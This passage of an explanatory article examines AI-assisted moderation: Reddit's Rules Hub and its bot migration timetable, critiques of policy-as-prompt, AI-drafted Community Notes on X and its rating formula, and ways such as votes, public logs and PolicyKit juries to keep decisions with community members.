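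Moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether a post that triggers one is sent to their queue, filtered or removed. Social Media Today quotes Reddit's promise that moderators will also be able to preview a rule before switching it on and read logs of how it performs. The logs include the reason for each action, so moderators can adjust a rule that the system keeps misapplying.

The preview could be the most useful of these controls. The home-repair moderators could run "Be kind to beginners" on 200 old replies to newcomers and compare the results with what they had decided at the time. They could then add "or talks down to" to the rule and run it again. If that changed the result for 12 of the 200 replies, 6% of decisions would depend on a phrase that members may never have discussed. Neumann and colleagues recommend such sensitivity tests. However, a preview tests only the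 current model, which Reddit can change.

According to the Reddit changelogs collected in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), subreddits created on or after 5 July began to get access to Rules Hub in August. On 9 September, Reddit extended access to communities with no AutoModerator rules and to moderators who had recently joined an early-access programme. The October changelog didn't mention Rules Hub, so established communities that rely on AutoModerator still had to sign up to try it.

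The September update also enabled the model to handle rules it could not support before. Reddit said that some rules "previously turned off may now be enabled" and promised to contact the affected communities beforehand. This suggests that when Reddit updates its model, software may begin enforcing a community's rule even though no moderator has edited anything.

### "Automod is load bearing"

Some moderators objected to the plan in r/modnews, the subreddit where Reddit announces changes to its moderation tools. According to *Reddit mods*, a newsletter article by Scott that quotes the discussion, one wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said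 the goal was still to move communities to Rules Hub.

The count of two rules out of eight comes from one moderator, before the September improvements, and it doesn't show how much work the tool could do. Rules Hub could handle most of the load if those two rules account for 900 of a subreddit's 1,000 monthly violations, but it would hardly help if they account for 30. The other six rules would probably need the most judgement, in which case moderators would still do the interpreting.

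Reddit has tried to reassure moderators. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) explains that Rules Hub and other tools, such as Post Guidance, are due to replace only AutoModerator's enforcement functions. The company said it would keep existing enforcement in place until moderators had helped it test and prove the replacements. Moderators still have reason to be wary, because in 2023 Reddit raised the price of access to its data, which forced popular outside apps such as Apollo to shut down and set off a protest across the site.

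Reddit also wants communities to depend less on minimum karma and account age, which it calls "invisible barriers" to newcomers. Scott points out that these barriers also stop people who open new accounts to get around a ban. Reddit is relying on AI to tell the two groups apart. A community that replaces a karma threshold with Reddit's own detection also lets the company make a decision that members' votes used to influence.

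### Outside bots move onto Reddit's platform

Many subreddits also use bots that volunteers wrote and run on their own computers. These reach Reddit through its public API, a channel through which outside programs can read and post. Reddit is closing that channel and moving the bots to its Developer Platform, with the stated aim of reducing scraping and automated abuse. It set the following timetable, according to Releasebot:

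- 31 October 2026: Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access.
- 12 January 2027: Reddit begins cutting off apps and users that haven't registered or answered its messages.
- March 2027: all remaining public access ends.

Reddit has set aside $1 million to help developers move their bots. In a statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *Old Reddit a threat to AI data scraping, says platform*, it promised to work on migrating "critical bots and moderator workflows". In its changelog, Reddit also asks moderators to get in touch if they don't know who maintains a bot their community relies on. Some bots' authors are evidently no longer involved, and any bot that nobody moves will stop working.

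Moving a moderation bot to Reddit's Developer Platform changes who can switch enforcement off, even if no community's rules change. A bot on a volunteer's own server already needed Reddit's permission to connect, but its owner controlled the code and where it ran. On the Developer Platform, Reddit also hosts the bot. On Wikipedia, by contrast, volunteers run ClueBot NG and any administrator can stop it.

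### Do members forget how to judge?

Neumann and colleagues argue that policy-as-prompt could weaken self-governing communities even if the model usually gets the answer right. Moderators use their knowledge of the community when they apply a rule, and they add to that knowledge by doing so. They then use this experience to discuss and revise the rules. If a model applies the rules, moderators lose this practice and have less experience to draw on in later revisions.

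A community whose model keeps misreading "Be kind to beginners" may also reword the rule until the model gets it right. The home-repair forum might end up with "Do not use sarcasm in replies to accounts less than 30 days old". That rule is easier to apply, but it forbids friendly sarcasm and permits plain contempt. In the view of Neumann and colleagues, the guidelines become whatever the system can apply, and community norms begin to change along with the technology.

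Neumann and colleagues make a parallel point about large companies, where policy specialists draft guidelines and then adjust them with moderators and outside experts, who come to understand the policy in the process. With policy-as-prompt, the company compresses the result into one text for a machine. Neumann and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Palla and colleagues, who wrote that "writing for machines relies on machine interpretation" and warned that the technology's abilities could start to determine what the policy is.

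*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* makes an argument but presents no new data, and some evidence from Reddit points against it. After AutoModerator arrived, moderators in the 156 subreddits that He and colleagues studied did more policing, particularly of subjective rules. They kept practising judgement because a keyword bot couldn't do it for them. A language model might take over those subjective cases, so the finding may not hold for one. It would be more likely to hold if doubtful cases went to the moderators' queue, so that people still decided them.

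Communities faced pressure to fit their rules to software before language models existed. r/Minecraft's self-promotion rule depended on a post's main purpose, which AutoModerator couldn't test. A language model can attempt that test, which may let a community keep its rule as members wrote it. Rewording a rule can also be good for a community if members discover through a model's mistake that they never agreed on what the rule meant, and then discuss it. The benefit depends largely on whether members see the new wording. Neumann and colleagues note that moderators may keep prompts secret to make evasion harder, in which case the rule in the prompt could differ from the one on the community's front page.

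### The case for rules in plain language

AutoModerator's more advanced rules use regular expressions, which are compact codes for patterns of text. For example, `\b\d{3}-\d{4}\b` matches a seven-digit phone number written with a hyphen. Few members can write these expressions or spot mistakes in them, so in many communities a single technically minded moderator controls how the filter behaves. Anybody can read a plain-language instruction to a language model, such as "Flag comments that mock someone for asking a basic question", and object to it. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of changing a rule by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model.

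More people are able to write an automated rule when they can do it in plain language, but on Reddit only moderators can use Rules Hub. An ordinary member of the home-repair forum could now draft a good prompt but would still have to persuade a moderator to adopt it.

Communities with too few moderators stand to gain the most from language-model moderation. *LLM-Mod* gives the example of r/AskReddit, which had 44.7 million members and 33 moderators. A new subreddit may have just one moderator, who doesn't have time to read every post or know how to set up AutoModerator. Without a language model, that subreddit may have no enforcement at all, and members who see rule-breaking go unanswered have reason to conclude that nobody minds it. *LLM-Mod* also notes that volunteer moderators often quit over policy conflicts with other moderators, and suggests that a consistent reading of the rules might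 ease these conflicts.

Models can also explain their judgements, whereas AutoModerator only gives explanations that moderators wrote in advance. In March 2026, Reddit announced AI-suggested reasons for removals, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). If the suggestions lead busy moderators to explain more removals, more authors will learn which rule they broke. But when a moderator removes a comment on instinct and accepts the suggested reason, the author receives the model's reason, which may differ from the moderator's.

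Explaining a rule to an angry person may be harder to hand over to AI. Conti, an expert interviewed by the *Columbia Journalism Review* for an article on the site Digg's use of AI in community moderation, thought AI could help people understand rules and accept the consequences of breaking them, but doubted that it could replace humans: "Most people will not accept being 'calmed down' by an AI chatbot."

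### Community Notes: machines draft and people rate

X, formerly Twitter, uses AI in a system that leaves the final judgement to its members. Community Notes are short pieces of context that appear beneath misleading posts. Volunteers used to write all of them, but in July 2025 X began a pilot in which AI programs can write them too. Only human volunteers can rate whether a note is helpful. A note doesn't remove the post, so it resembles a critical reply, one of the peer sanctions that members of any forum can impose.

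X publishes the method that selects notes for display. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that person *u* will give note *n* as

rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*<sub>*u*</sub> × *f*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where *μ* is the average of all ratings, *i*<sub>*u*</sub> is how generous the person is, and *f*<sub>*u*</sub> and *f*<sub>*n*</sub> place the person and the note on a scale of opinion that the software works out from past ratings. What remains, *i*<sub>*n*</sub>, is the note's appeal to people whatever their opinions. X shows a note when this number passes a threshold of about 0.4.

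Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the average is 0.5, and raters belong to two opposed camps at +1 and −1 on the scale. If one camp rates a note helpful and the other rates it unhelpful, the ratings fit *f*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.5 and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0, so the note stays hidden. If both camps rate it helpful, then *f*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0 and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.5, and the note appears. An AI program therefore can't get a note shown by appealing to only one camp, however many drafts it writes.

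Machines still influence the outcome, because they choose which posts to write about and how to frame them. They may also produce more notes than volunteers can rate. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes had never been published, so drafting wasn't the main bottleneck. If volunteers cast 100,000 ratings a week, 1,000 notes would get an average of 100 ratings each, but 10,000 notes would get only ten. The researchers who proposed the mixed system, some of them X employees, listed overloaded raters among its risks, along with people losing interest in writing notes.

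Note submissions were falling before AI programs began writing notes. NBC News counted about half as many in May 2025 as in January, so a later drop in human-written notes wouldn't be enough to show that the programs displaced human writers. X publishes the notes and ratings, so researchers can check whether people who stopped writing notes kept rating them. If they did, the AI programs would have changed members' enforcement work without ending it.

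### Ways to keep the decision with members

A forum that uses a language model still has several ways to give members a say, but most of the evidence for these arrangements comes from settings without a language model.

| Arrangement | What members decide | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A vote before adopting the tool | Whether software enforces a rule at all | Groups in laboratory games cooperated more under fines they had voted for |
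| Public logs and prompts | Whether to challenge a decision or the wording | Some Minecraft servers and subreddits publish logs; their effect on members' own enforcement is unmeasured |
| Human review before removal | Each flagged case, though usually through moderators | Flags strongly influence the people who review them |
| Feedback to the model | Whether a judgement was right | Molina and Sundar found that it raised trust |
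| Members rate what machines draft | Whether the result appears | X has used this for notes since 2025 |
| Member-written procedures | Who decides, and how the rules change | Working examples, but little evidence on members' behaviour |

Voting has the best experimental support and is easy to try. The home-repair moderators could ask members to approve "Be kind to beginners" as an automated rule for three months, then vote again after reading its log. This would come close to what Ostrom meant by a say in the rules. It might work less well than in the laboratory, because perhaps only a few regulars would vote on a rule that mostly affects newcomers.

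Public logs would show members what the model treats as unkind, and if the prompt were published too, members could compare it with the rule they agreed on. Reddit has moved partway towards this. Since late July 2026, according to Releasebot, its moderation logs have covered more categories of the company's own removals, with the removed content and the reason. These entries help moderators see what Reddit does in their subreddit, but ordinary members can read them only if the moderators publish the log.

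Neumann and colleagues argue that AI should only assist people's decisions or supplement their deliberations, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision and members must be able to contest it. But software can also sway the people who review its output. On English Wikipedia, flags from software made editors much more likely to revert an edit. The Next Web cites Wharton research in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the outputs were right, but moderators working through a long queue probably defer to the model. They could test this by adding some unflagged comments to the queue and hiding the model's judgements.

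PolicyKit gives members the most control. Amy Zhang, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein released it in 2020 as software that lets an online community write its own decision-making procedures and runs them automatically. A procedure is a short program that determines whether an action, such as deleting a message, can go ahead. Changing a procedure is also an action, so members can require a vote before anyone alters the rules. Its creators showed that it could run a random jury, a caucus with several stages, a reputation system and a promotion process modelled on Wikipedia's.

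In the home-repair forum, the model could flag a comment as unkind and PolicyKit could ask seven randomly chosen members to judge it, with four votes needed for removal. If each juror independently had a 70% chance of matching the view that most members would reach after a full discussion, the jury would match it about 87% of the time. Serving on juries would also give members practice in judging, which Neumann and colleagues fear they will lose. If the model flagged 50 comments a day, the forum would need 350 votes a day, or one every other day from each of 700 active members.

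Members might not want to vote on cases or accept the verdicts, given that Facebook users in Pan and colleagues' experiment rated juries of strangers below expert panels. PolicyKit's creators showed what communities could build with it, but not whether members would keep voting. Writing a procedure takes programming skill, though a language model could now draft one from a plain description. PolicyKit runs outside the platform it governs, so a subreddit that wanted to use it after March 2027 would need a version that runs on Reddit's Developer Platform.
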